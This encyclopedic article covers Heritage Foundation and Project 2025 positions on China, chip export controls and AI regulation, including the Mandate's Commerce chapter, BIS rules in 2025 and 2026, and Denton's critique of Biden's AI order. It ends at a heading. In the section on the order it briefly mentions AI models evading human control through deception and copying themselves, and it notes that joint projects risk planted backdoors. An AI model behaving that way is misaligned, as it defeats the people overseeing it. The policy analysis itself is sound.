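# The Heritage Foundation and Project 2025 on China and artificial intelligence

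## Heritage, its technology staff and Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank in Washington whose staff write policy proposals for Republican presidents and members of Congress. It led Project 2025, an effort to prepare policies and people for a conservative administration taking office in January 2025. Its work on China and artificial intelligence (AI) in these years came from two groups of writers who hardly overlapped. In Project 2025's policy book, former officials and outside experts called for much tighter export controls on China. Export controls are rules on which American goods, software and technology foreign buyers may have, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, applies them. Heritage's own technology staff published articles, testimony and papers on AI, first against President Biden's policy and later on how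 far government should regulate AI under President Trump.

### Project 2025 and the Mandate

Heritage has published *Mandate for Leadership* for presidential elections since 1981. The first edition reached The Washington Post's paperback bestseller list, according to the Heritage Foundation's release on the latest one. In Project 2025's *Foreword*, Heritage claims "a small but pivotal role" in the conservative victories that followed the late 1970s. The ninth edition, Dans and Groves's *Mandate for Leadership: The Conservative Promise* (2023), is known as the Mandate. It has 30 chapters and 920 pages, and came out in April 2023, a year and a half before the election and earlier in the election cycle than any previous edition.

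Paul Dans, one of the two editors, directed the project from Heritage. His job covered policy and personnel, including training for people who might take posts in the next administration. More than fifty organisations, including Heritage, sat on the advisory board. Project 2025's *Policy Agenda* puts the number of scholars and policy experts involved at more than 400, and describes Heritage as "facilitating" work that belonged to the entire conservative movement. This understates Heritage's role, since it employed both editors and published the book, but it is a fair description of who did the writing, because most of the chapter authors worked elsewhere.

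The Mandate became a liability in the 2024 campaign, when Democrats presented it as Trump's real programme. In July 2024 Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that he knew nothing about Project 2025 and had no idea who was behind it. But Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* reported that some of his closest advisers had written parts of it, including Russell Vought, who later became White House budget director. After Trump returned to office, the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily noted in *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* that he had disavowed the plan but that some of his early actions, such as the purge of the federal workforce, followed it closely.

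Heritage later told donors in a fundraising email that more than half of the plan was in place. The Center for Progressive Reform, a left-leaning opponent, had earlier found that the administration had acted on 283 of 532 recommended actions, or 53 percent, Bloomberg Government reported. Acting on a recommendation is a looser test than carrying it out. Both figures also cover the whole plan, so the share for a single chapter could be much higher or lower.

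The Washington Times (2025) reported that more than a dozen Heritage scholars and staff left in December 2025 for Advancing American Freedom, the group founded by former Vice President Mike Pence. They included John Malcolm, who had directed Heritage's legal centre, and several of his colleagues there. OPB's *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving to join with Mike Pence* (2025) reported that a Heritage executive accused some of those leaving of "disloyalty" and said the departures made room for a more focused team.

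### The technology center

Heritage's technology unit began as the Center for Technology Policy, part of its institute for national security and foreign policy. When the Heritage Foundation announced the center, it put Klon Kitchen, a technology fellow there since 2018, in charge. The remit ranged from global technological competition and homeland security to the social and economic effects of technology at home. Lora Ries became director in early 2021. That April the Heritage Foundation announced two new research fellows, hired "amidst growing threats from Big Tech censorship to China's increasing cyber aggression". The unit's purpose thus reflected both suspicion of the large American technology companies and alarm about China well before its staff wrote much about AI.

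One of the two, Kara Frederick, had worked for six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense, deploying to Afghanistan three times, and had then led counterterrorism programmes at Facebook. She came to Heritage from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, where she had studied technology and national security. At Heritage she became director of the unit, by then called the Tech Policy Center. The other new fellow, Dustin Carmack, had been chief of staff to the director of national intelligence and later wrote a chapter of the Mandate.

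Jake Denton, who graduated from American University in 2021, held a much more junior post under Frederick. His Heritage Foundation staff page, *Jake Denton*, gives his title as research associate and lists commentaries on TikTok, Google and Apple from 2022 onwards, and on AI from 2023.

Both moved into the second Trump administration. ProPublica's *Kara Frederick* contains Frederick's financial disclosure, a form that senior officials must file. According to the form, she worked at Heritage from May 2021 until January 2025, when she became senior policy advisor to the White House deputy chief of staff. She also reported $7,000 from the Trump-Vance transition, the team that prepared the new administration.

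Denton became chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He announced the appointment on X, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported it on 10 February 2025 as one of several hires of people sceptical of the big technology companies. He replaced Stephanie Nguyen, a Biden-era appointee, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Denton's disclosure, in ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton*, confirms his title and lists Heritage as his previous employer. The agenda for FTC's *The Attention Economy*, a workshop held on 4 June 2025, gives the same title. He had left the post by 5 December, the date of FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), which lists Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology. The post gave Denton influence over how the government treats Google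 or Meta, but the FTC does not license chip exports, so his appointment is poor evidence that Heritage's China policy had reached government.

Heritage renamed the unit at about the time these two left. Frederick's disclosure has the old name, while the FTC's June 2025 agenda lists Wesley Hodges as director of the Center for Technology and the Human Person. Heritage called him acting director on its staff page (Heritage Foundation, *Wesley Hodges*) and in its July statement welcoming the White House's AI Action Plan (Heritage Foundation 2025). By May 2026, the FTC's *Bureau Directors* listed a Wesley Hodges as head of the commission's Office of Congressional Relations. The list has no biographies, and the name alone doesn't establish that this is the same man.

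Two appointments in 2026 gave the center people with longer records in technology policy. On 10 March the Heritage Foundation (2026) announced Dean Ball as a visiting fellow. Ball had been senior policy advisor for AI and emerging technology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whereas Frederick and Denton had left Heritage for government. On 1 June the Heritage Foundation (2026) named Bret Swanson as the center's director. Swanson had run Entropy Economics, a technology research and advisory firm, since 2008. From 2013 to 2023 he was also a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, where he helped found the technology research program. Heritage now described the center's task as aligning technology with "human flourishing, safety, and traditional American values". This was a change of emphasis for a unit that began inside a national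 security institute, although national security remained one of its concerns.

Heritage's technology center shared the subjects of China and computer chips with its Asian Studies Center, where Jeff Smith, the director, and Bryan Burack, a policy adviser on China, wrote about both. A Heritage position on selling advanced chips to China may therefore come from a China specialist with no particular interest in domestic AI regulation.

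### Who wrote the Commerce chapter

The Mandate's export control proposals are in chapter 21, on the Commerce Department, and accounts differ on who wrote it. In National Law Review's *A Roadmap for Export Controls?* (2025), lawyers at Sheppard Mullin wrote that James Rockas and Robert Burkett, both by then senior officials at BIS, "are listed as authors of the chapter". Export Compliance Daily named Thomas Gilman as the author and described Rockas as one of eight people given special recognition for their help.

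The book confirms the newsletter's account. *Department of Commerce* carries only Gilman's name. In a note at the end, he thanks "over a dozen alumni" of the department, singles out eight contributors, including Rockas and Burkett, and takes sole responsibility for the content. The front pages of the Mandate list authors and contributors separately, with a biography of Gilman among the authors and Rockas and Burkett only among the contributors.

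Gilman was chief financial officer of the Commerce Department in Trump's first term, after more than forty years in the car industry, including as chief executive of Chrysler Financial. He does not appear to have specialised in export controls. One of the eight contributors, the lawyer Nazak Nikakhtar, did specialise in them and was acting head of BIS in the first Trump administration. She may well have shaped the export control pages, but Gilman does not say who helped with what, and the chapter also covers the census, patents and the weather service.

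The lawyers' mistake matters little in practice, because the three men were close. Gilman was a director of ACLJ Action, a conservative advocacy group, and Rockas was its executive director. The Mandate lists Burkett's affiliation as ACLJ Action too. Rockas joined BIS in January 2025 and was acting under secretary, its top post, for most of February. Burkett, the bureau's chief of staff, replaced him at the end of that month. By April, Rockas was deputy under secretary, Burkett was again described as chief of staff, and Trump had nominated Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, to lead the bureau permanently.

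Two people who had helped with the Commerce chapter each ran BIS, the agency it sought to change, for a few weeks, though it is less clear what they did in the post. Three people familiar with the matter told Export Compliance Daily that Rockas led a review of export licence applications, which left many new ones on hold, and that he seemed to have little expertise in the field. A former senior official complained to senators that staff were printing out applications on which the agencies had already agreed so that the acting under secretary could decide them himself, which the official said breached the export control statute. BIS gave no public explanation and resumed work on some licences around the time Rockas was replaced. One person who knew his thinking said he favoured some of the Mandate's recommendations, but that is weak evidence that the pause implemented Project 2025. A freeze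 on licences also differs from the permanent rule changes Gilman had proposed.

### Whose view a Heritage publication states

Of the technology staff described above, only Carmack and Ries appear among the Mandate's authors or contributors. Smith and Burack of the Asian Studies Center are not listed either. Readers therefore cannot simply assume that the people who wrote about AI for Heritage also wrote the export control plan, or that their articles are commentary on it.

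Project 2025 warns at the head of the Mandate's contributor list that neither the contributors nor their organisations, which include Heritage, are unanimous about the recommendations. Gilman acknowledges such differences in his own chapter. For example, he reports that many free traders regard duties against goods sold below a fair price as protectionism, while other conservatives defend them as a correction to foreign governments' interference, and he suggests improvements that both sides might accept.

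Heritage's papers carry a disclaimer. Swanson and Richards's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), an AI policy agenda published three weeks after Swanson's appointment, states on its first page that it should not be taken as "necessarily reflecting the views of The Heritage Foundation". An opinion piece by a research associate seems unlikely to represent the institution's position more than a numbered paper by the center's director does. A news release in Heritage's name is closer to an official position, though the July 2025 release on the AI Action Plan consists mostly of praise from Hodges.

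Despite the disclaimers, Heritage employs these people and publishes their work under its name, so a view that several of them repeat over some years is reasonable evidence of Heritage's position. It is weaker evidence when the staff change. The technology center went from Frederick to Hodges to Swanson between January 2025 and June 2026, and a shift in what it published on AI over those months could mean that Heritage had changed its mind, or only that someone else was writing.

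## The Project 2025 plan for export controls on China

The Mandate's plan for export controls (pages 671–674) mostly concerns the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS applies to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

### What Gilman proposed

Gilman argued that for two decades China and other adversaries had obtained American technology through ordinary trade and universities, and had used it to advance in semiconductors, AI and hypersonic weapons. He put much of the blame on Export Control Reform, a government-wide effort between 2008 and 2016 that loosened the EAR, and wanted those changes reversed. He also wanted BIS to act immediately and seek allies' support afterwards. When the United States acts alone, foreign suppliers can sell what American ones may not, but Gilman thought waiting for allies was more dangerous.

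Several proposals concerned how BIS makes decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the bureau to control "emerging and foundational" technologies, and by Gilman's count it had controlled just over 40. He proposed letting any company, private body or government agency nominate a technology at any time. BIS would publish the nominations every quarter without naming their sponsors, take public comment, and explain its decisions. A company could then anonymously propose controls on a competitor's product, a risk Gilman did not discuss.

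The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all review licence applications, and Gilman objected to BIS's power to overrule the other three. Under his plan, each department would have one vote, and disputes they could not settle would go to the national security adviser and the four secretaries. BIS would also have to refuse licences for exports to any country that does not permit adequate end-use checks, in which American officials verify who is using an exported product and for what. Gilman gave China and Russia as examples. Taken literally, this rule would end licensed exports to China until Beijing allowed adequate checks.

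Gilman also wanted more Chinese companies on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS often refuses these licences, and he wanted it to refuse them for the Chinese companies as a matter of policy. His reason was military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology serve its armed forces. If every private company must hand its technology to the state, there is little point in distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones. If a cold war with China had already begun, as he said many believed, then Gilman thought decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade and technology ties, was necessary, and the government should prohibit or control all exports to China unless there was a good reason, such as food or medical aid.

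Finally, Gilman wanted an executive order extending export controls to Americans' personal data, and wanted BIS to add WeChat and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to the Entity List. He expected the listing to block updates and soon make the apps unusable in the United States. He did not explain how a list that restricts what others supply to a company would stop that company from sending updates to its American users.

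### The nine changes to the regulations

Gilman listed nine priorities for revising the EAR, all aimed at "countries of concern" such as China and Russia.

| Provision | What it means | Gilman's change |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | The test of whether a part falls under the same controls as the equipment it fits | Close what he considered a loophole |
| Country groups | Lettered lists that determine how strictly BIS treats a destination | Move China and Russia to group D or E |
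| Licence exceptions | Standing permission to export certain controlled items without applying for a licence | Eliminate |
| Foreign direct product rules | Controls on goods made abroad using American technology, software or equipment | Broaden |
| De minimis threshold | The share of controlled American content up to which a foreign-made product escapes the EAR | Cut from 25 percent to 10, or to 0 for critical technologies |
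| Deemed exports | Release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's country | Tighten |
| Fundamental research | An exemption for university research of a kind that scholars normally publish | Narrow |
| Standards-setting | Permission to share certain technology while drafting industry standards | Eliminate for controlled entities and countries |
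| Published information | An exemption for technology already open to the public | "Improve", with no details |

Suppose a German company makes a $100,000 instrument containing $18,000 of American components that would need a licence to go to China. Under a 25 percent de minimis threshold, the company can sell the instrument to China without regard to the EAR, because the controlled American content is only 18 percent. Under a threshold of 10 percent or zero, the EAR apply, and the company must find out whether this product and this buyer require an American licence. A threshold of zero would also cover an instrument with only $500 of such components. Lowering the threshold to either level would give the company a reason to buy its components outside the United States.

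Foreign direct product rules can cover the same instrument even if it has no American parts, because they depend on how a company made the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* reports that between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million of sensors and automotive software from abroad to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List. The goods were foreign-made but subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule, and Bosch had no licence. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million.

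The proposals on research and publication face a legal obstacle. Sheppard Mullin lawyers pointed out in National Law Review that the research exemption rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that requiring government approval before publication could violate it. They still expected the administration to try to restrict the exemption, for example by excluding people affiliated with certain foreign universities.

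### How well the claims hold up

The proposal on country groups seems to rest on a mistake, since China was already in group D when the Mandate appeared. Subgroup D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, which China has been under since 1989. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates one licence requirement for companies based in D:5 countries to November 2023. China was still in D:5 in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Only a move to group E, which includes Iran and North Korea, would have changed much. It would also have made part of the de minimis proposal redundant, because the 10 percent threshold already applies to that group.

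Gilman also wrote that BIS "currently denies just 1.2 percent of export licenses", and suggested that such figures would help Congress judge whether BIS was protecting national security. But the number covers licences for every destination, so it does not measure how BIS treated China. Even a rate for China alone would be hard to interpret, because companies tend not to apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. A strict and well-understood policy can therefore produce few denials.

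Gilman charges that the government had ignored technology transfer or made it easier, but he omits the largest recent counterexample. In October 2022, six months before the Mandate came out, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Gilman's endnotes cite web pages consulted in December 2022 and March 2023, so he had time to address it.

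Before Trump returned to office, President Biden's administration also did some of what Gilman asked for. Gilman counted just over 500 Chinese companies on the Entity List. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of Chinese entities on the list above 1,000, with more than 300 added in 2024. The bureau also widened the foreign direct product rules in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A tighter rule in force in 2025 therefore may not be a result of Project 2025.

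### How little the plan said about AI

Gilman mentioned AI four times in the Commerce chapter, always in passing. One mention is in the export control pages, in a list of fields where China had advanced. The other three refer to AI as a tool for catching duty evasion, an emerging technology to monitor and a subject for patent reform. He did not discuss AI chips, cloud computing or model weights, the trained parameters of AI models.

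The passage on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, does not mention AI, although NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Gilman wanted to privatise its advisory service for manufacturers, turn more federally funded research into products, and get more Americans onto international standards bodies while excluding participants from China. The last aim fits poorly with his export control plan, because ending the permission to share technology in standards work would make it harder for American companies to take part wherever Chinese ones were present.

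Brendan Carr's chapter of the Mandate, on the Federal Communications Commission, came closer to the later debate. Carr, then an FCC commissioner, argued that American companies were aiding China's AI ambitions by giving it access to powerful cloud computing, and called for a plan to stop them. He also wanted to ban TikTok.

### What BIS did in 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries. Until then the restrictions applied only to organisations named on the list, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. This went beyond Gilman's plan, which asked only for more names on the list. The rule took effect at once, but on 10 November BIS suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Bureau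 of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce.

In August 2025, BIS ended an arrangement that let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their factories in China without licences. This was closer to the Mandate's opposition to licence exceptions. BIS still intended to grant licences for running existing factories, but not for expanding or improving them.

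The Trump administration instead loosened controls on AI chips. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but Trump reversed the ban in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August he agreed to speed up the licences in return for 15 percent of the sales revenue. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200.

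The H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January 2026. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. These safeguards are weaker than the inspections Gilman wanted, because the buyer does the screening and the testing happens before the chips leave the country.

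BIS also loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. It moved the country out of two subgroups of Country Group D and into the favoured group A:5, and allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without licences.

Then in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips can rent time on them in a data centre abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or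 posts to users. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States from this requirement.

Parts of this rule resemble Gilman's plan. The data centre control has no de minimis threshold, and BIS threatened trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, instead of waiting for their agreement. The rule differs from his plan in that applications are reviewed case by case, and in who wrote it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Gilman had wanted other agencies to have more say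 over licences, but he hadn't proposed that they write the bureau's rules.

Overall, the Mandate was a poor guide to chip policy, even though two of its contributors held senior posts at BIS in 2025. Trump was willing to relax export controls in exchange for revenue or calm with Beijing, a possibility Gilman's plan did not address. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, still described a choice between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement, and called a middle path the most likely outcome.

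### Heritage and the argument over chip sales

Heritage's China specialists opposed the sales. Their argument began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to license advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. Trump officials announced in May that they would drop it. In *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, Smith and Burack (2025) accepted that the rule needed substantial reworking but urged the administration to replace it quickly with a framework for both chips and model weights that would spread American technology to trusted partners and keep it from China.

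They conceded that companies often violate export controls and that controls become less effective over time, but argued that well-enforced controls could slow China for at least a few years during a critical period for AI. They warned that Western companies were selling Chinese firms access to restricted chips through the cloud, and that China was using shell companies to set up data centres abroad. They also worried about planned chip sales to the Gulf, because G42, the Emirates' national technology company, had close ties to Huawei.

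The November 2026 rule met part of this request by restricting the cloud access that Smith and Burack had complained about. But it also formally rescinded Biden's Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster noted, removed the control category for model weights. Smith and Burack had not explained how their framework would sort countries, and American partners had disliked the sorting more than any other part of Biden's rule.

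Supporters of chip sales argue that controls defeat their own purpose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military, but its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) called giving up the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". After the H200 announcement, ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) predicted that sales would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for research into the next American chips, and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. It objected only to the government's planned 25 percent fee, which it said would reduce those gains. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) added that cutting off supply would push China to develop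 its own chips more effectively.

Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, dismissed as fanciful the idea of keeping China "hooked" on American chips. China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, well before the controls, and Xi Jinping had ordered officials to end reliance on foreign technology. Beijing had also banned Chinese companies from buying the H20. Smith and Burack also denied that Chinese chips already matched American ones. A Commerce Department official had estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 advanced AI chips, and other estimates were closer to a million, compared with about 10 million for Nvidia. Feith (2026) gave the Senate estimates for 2026 that showed a wider gap. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, American production would be about 6.9 million and Huawei's between 62,000 and 160,000.

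Smith and Burack have the stronger argument about dependence, because China will become dependent only if Beijing allows it. The H20 ban suggests it won't, and Lawfare later reported that China was approving but limiting imports of the chips covered by Trump's new policy. Their point about scarcity also weakens the revenue argument, because sales to China add little to Nvidia's research budget if it can sell every chip it makes elsewhere. Their answer to Brookings is weaker. Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips, so banning their sale to China gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to compete for, even if China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before.

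Heritage kept to this position as Trump moved away from it. In *Don't Feed the Beast*, published on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, Smith (2025) called the proposed sales "a colossal mistake" and trusted the president to refuse them. He described Heritage as a strong supporter of controls on advanced chips and cited its 2023 paper on a new cold war with China. But he allowed that Heritage would need to rethink its case if China produced competitive chips in similar quantities.

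By 2026 the emphasis had moved to enforcement and legislation. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) of the technology center backed the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the location of advanced chips sold abroad. In August Heritage Action, the foundation's separate lobbying organisation, and two other conservative groups asked House Republican leaders to put that bill and two others into the annual defence act (The Daily Signal, *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China*, 2026). One of the others, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 in January, despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser.

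Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and allow sales of others only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. The bill would not ban the H200 sales that Smith had opposed. Senator Jim Banks (2026), its Senate sponsor, presented it as a way to write the controls in Trump's H200 rule into law. By supporting it, Heritage Action was trying to make the conditions on H200 sales permanent, eight months after Smith had asked Trump not to allow the sales at all.

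## Frederick and Denton against Biden's AI policy

In October 2023, two years before the dispute over the H200, Frederick and Denton (2023) of Heritage's technology staff argued in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* that the United States should not work with China on AI at all. President Biden had said that emerging technologies should be "tools of opportunity", and had promised to work with "our competitors" to use AI for good. Frederick and Denton agreed with the first remark but thought that keeping the promise would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for AI.

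### The case against working with China

Frederick and Denton began with China's use of AI, writing that if cooperation requires a common vision of how to use the technology, "America and China couldn't be further apart". Within China, a state data system uses AI to flag whole categories of people for detention in Xinjiang, and a surveillance project called Sharp Eyes analyses people's movements, medical records and online behaviour. China also exports such systems. Frederick and Denton counted 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries, and gave the example of Ecuador, where Huawei helped build a network of over 4,000 cameras for the police and intelligence services.

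They also feared that cooperation would strengthen the Chinese military. Like Gilman, they pointed to military-civil fusion. They quoted Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2019 that American technology companies working in China gave its military "a direct benefit".

This is good evidence against helping China build AI, but Biden's policy was narrower. On 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It commits the government to promoting "AI safety and security principles and actions" with other countries, including competitors. Frederick and Denton did not distinguish between developing AI with China and agreeing with China on how to limit AI's dangers.

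Rivals can agree on limits without holding similar views about surveillance or liberty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accident would have endangered both countries. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

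However, Bucknall and colleagues also partly support Frederick and Denton. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may expose secrets, and a joint project gives either side a chance to plant a backdoor. They think the most suitable subjects for cooperation are methods of verifying what the other side is doing with AI, and shared protocols. The Heritage article therefore makes a reasonable case against most joint research, but not against agreements like the one on nuclear weapons.

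As an alternative to cooperation, Frederick and Denton proposed three things:

- The United States should assert itself more in the international bodies that set technical standards, where China had been gaining influence.
- American companies should open-source elements of their AI, as OpenAI had done in 2019 with a smaller version of its GPT-2 language model, so that outsiders could find and fix potential malicious uses.
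- The government, and especially Congress, should promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a model arrived at its output, so that the people it affects can audit it.

The second proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of the article, since Chinese companies and the Chinese military can download an open model too. Frederick and Denton thought openness would help establish American technology as superior before China could standardise its own, but they did not weigh this benefit against how openness could help China. They also did not say whether the law should require companies to provide explainable AI.

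### What the Biden order required of developers

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

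Companies had to report their current and planned training of such models, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

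The Commerce Department was to define which models the rules covered. Until it did, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

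The order also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. This addressed the cloud access that Smith and Burack complained about in 2025.

Section 4.2 did not require a model to pass a test, or a company to wait for permission before releasing it. Many critics still thought the president had exceeded his powers. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which presidents had traditionally used to direct private industry in defence emergencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* (2023). In an opening statement at a congressional hearing, a House member objected that Congress had not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Denton's objections were about the design of the rules.

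### Denton's objections

Denton criticized Biden's AI order in comments to Fox News in January 2024, as the administration began to apply the reporting rules. His comments in Lee (2024), *Biden's push to regulate new tech is 'misguided,' expert warns*, are four sentences long, and the Heritage Foundation's list of his publications up to that April includes no paper on the order. Two articles he wrote a few months later, about European and Californian law, give more of his reasoning.

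His main complaint was the order's "preoccupation with model size and computing power, rather than actual use case". An example shows what he meant. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training data. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

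6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the company would have to report. The two models would probably have almost the same abilities. The company would have to report the larger one even if customers used it only to write advertisements, and would not have to report the smaller one even if customers used it to look for weaknesses in power grids.

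The complaint fairly describes section 4.2, but not the whole order. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) also covers measures on particular uses of AI, for instance in critical infrastructure and federal benefits. Even section 4.2 defines a dual-use model by what it can do. Commerce could replace the computing threshold, which was a temporary substitute for that definition.

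*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main defence of this substitute. A company can estimate the computing a model will need before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do or who will use it. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. A company that uses less computing to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, because 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models had exceeded the threshold as of April 2025, but projects between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

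Heim and Koessler call computing power a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. They agree with Denton that rules on issues like discrimination in hiring should depend on how people use AI. But such rules would do little about the dangers listed in the order. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will ignore a rule against using AI to do it, so the government has reason to find out beforehand whether a model could help.

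The threshold has since become harder to defend because newer models can perform much better when given more computing while they answer a question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that a model trained with 10^24 operations could, with 10,000 times the usual computing per answer, perform like one trained with 10^27. Such a model would fall far below Biden's threshold, although Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that thresholds remain useful for initial screening but cannot regulate AI alone. This supports Denton's conclusion more than his reasoning, since he wanted rules on use and did not argue that computing had become a poor measure of ability.

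Denton also objected to "blurred lines and loosely defined reporting requirements". This was a reasonable complaint in January 2024, because NIST's testing guidance was not due until late July and phrases such as "could be easily modified" are open to dispute. The administration added to the confusion by overstating what the order did. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar", but the order set no such standard. Still, the computing threshold was the least vague part of the rules. A rule based on use would have required officials to decide which uses counted and how much a developer should have foreseen.

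Denton predicted that the vagueness would lead to "selective, inconsistent enforcement". He gave no example, and the rules had only just come into force. Officials had little room to be selective about whether a model exceeded 10^26 operations, but they might have accepted a thin safety report from one company and rejected a similar one from another. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was only a year to test the prediction.

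Finally, Denton argued that oversight would probably be ineffective because regulators know so much less than companies. Regulators do know less, and the order left companies to run most of the tests themselves, but mandatory reporting is one of the few ways to narrow that gap. The objection also applies at least as strongly to regulating uses of AI, the approach Denton preferred, because regulators would then need to know about thousands of businesses that use AI as well as the few that develop the largest models.

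### Whether he opposed all oversight

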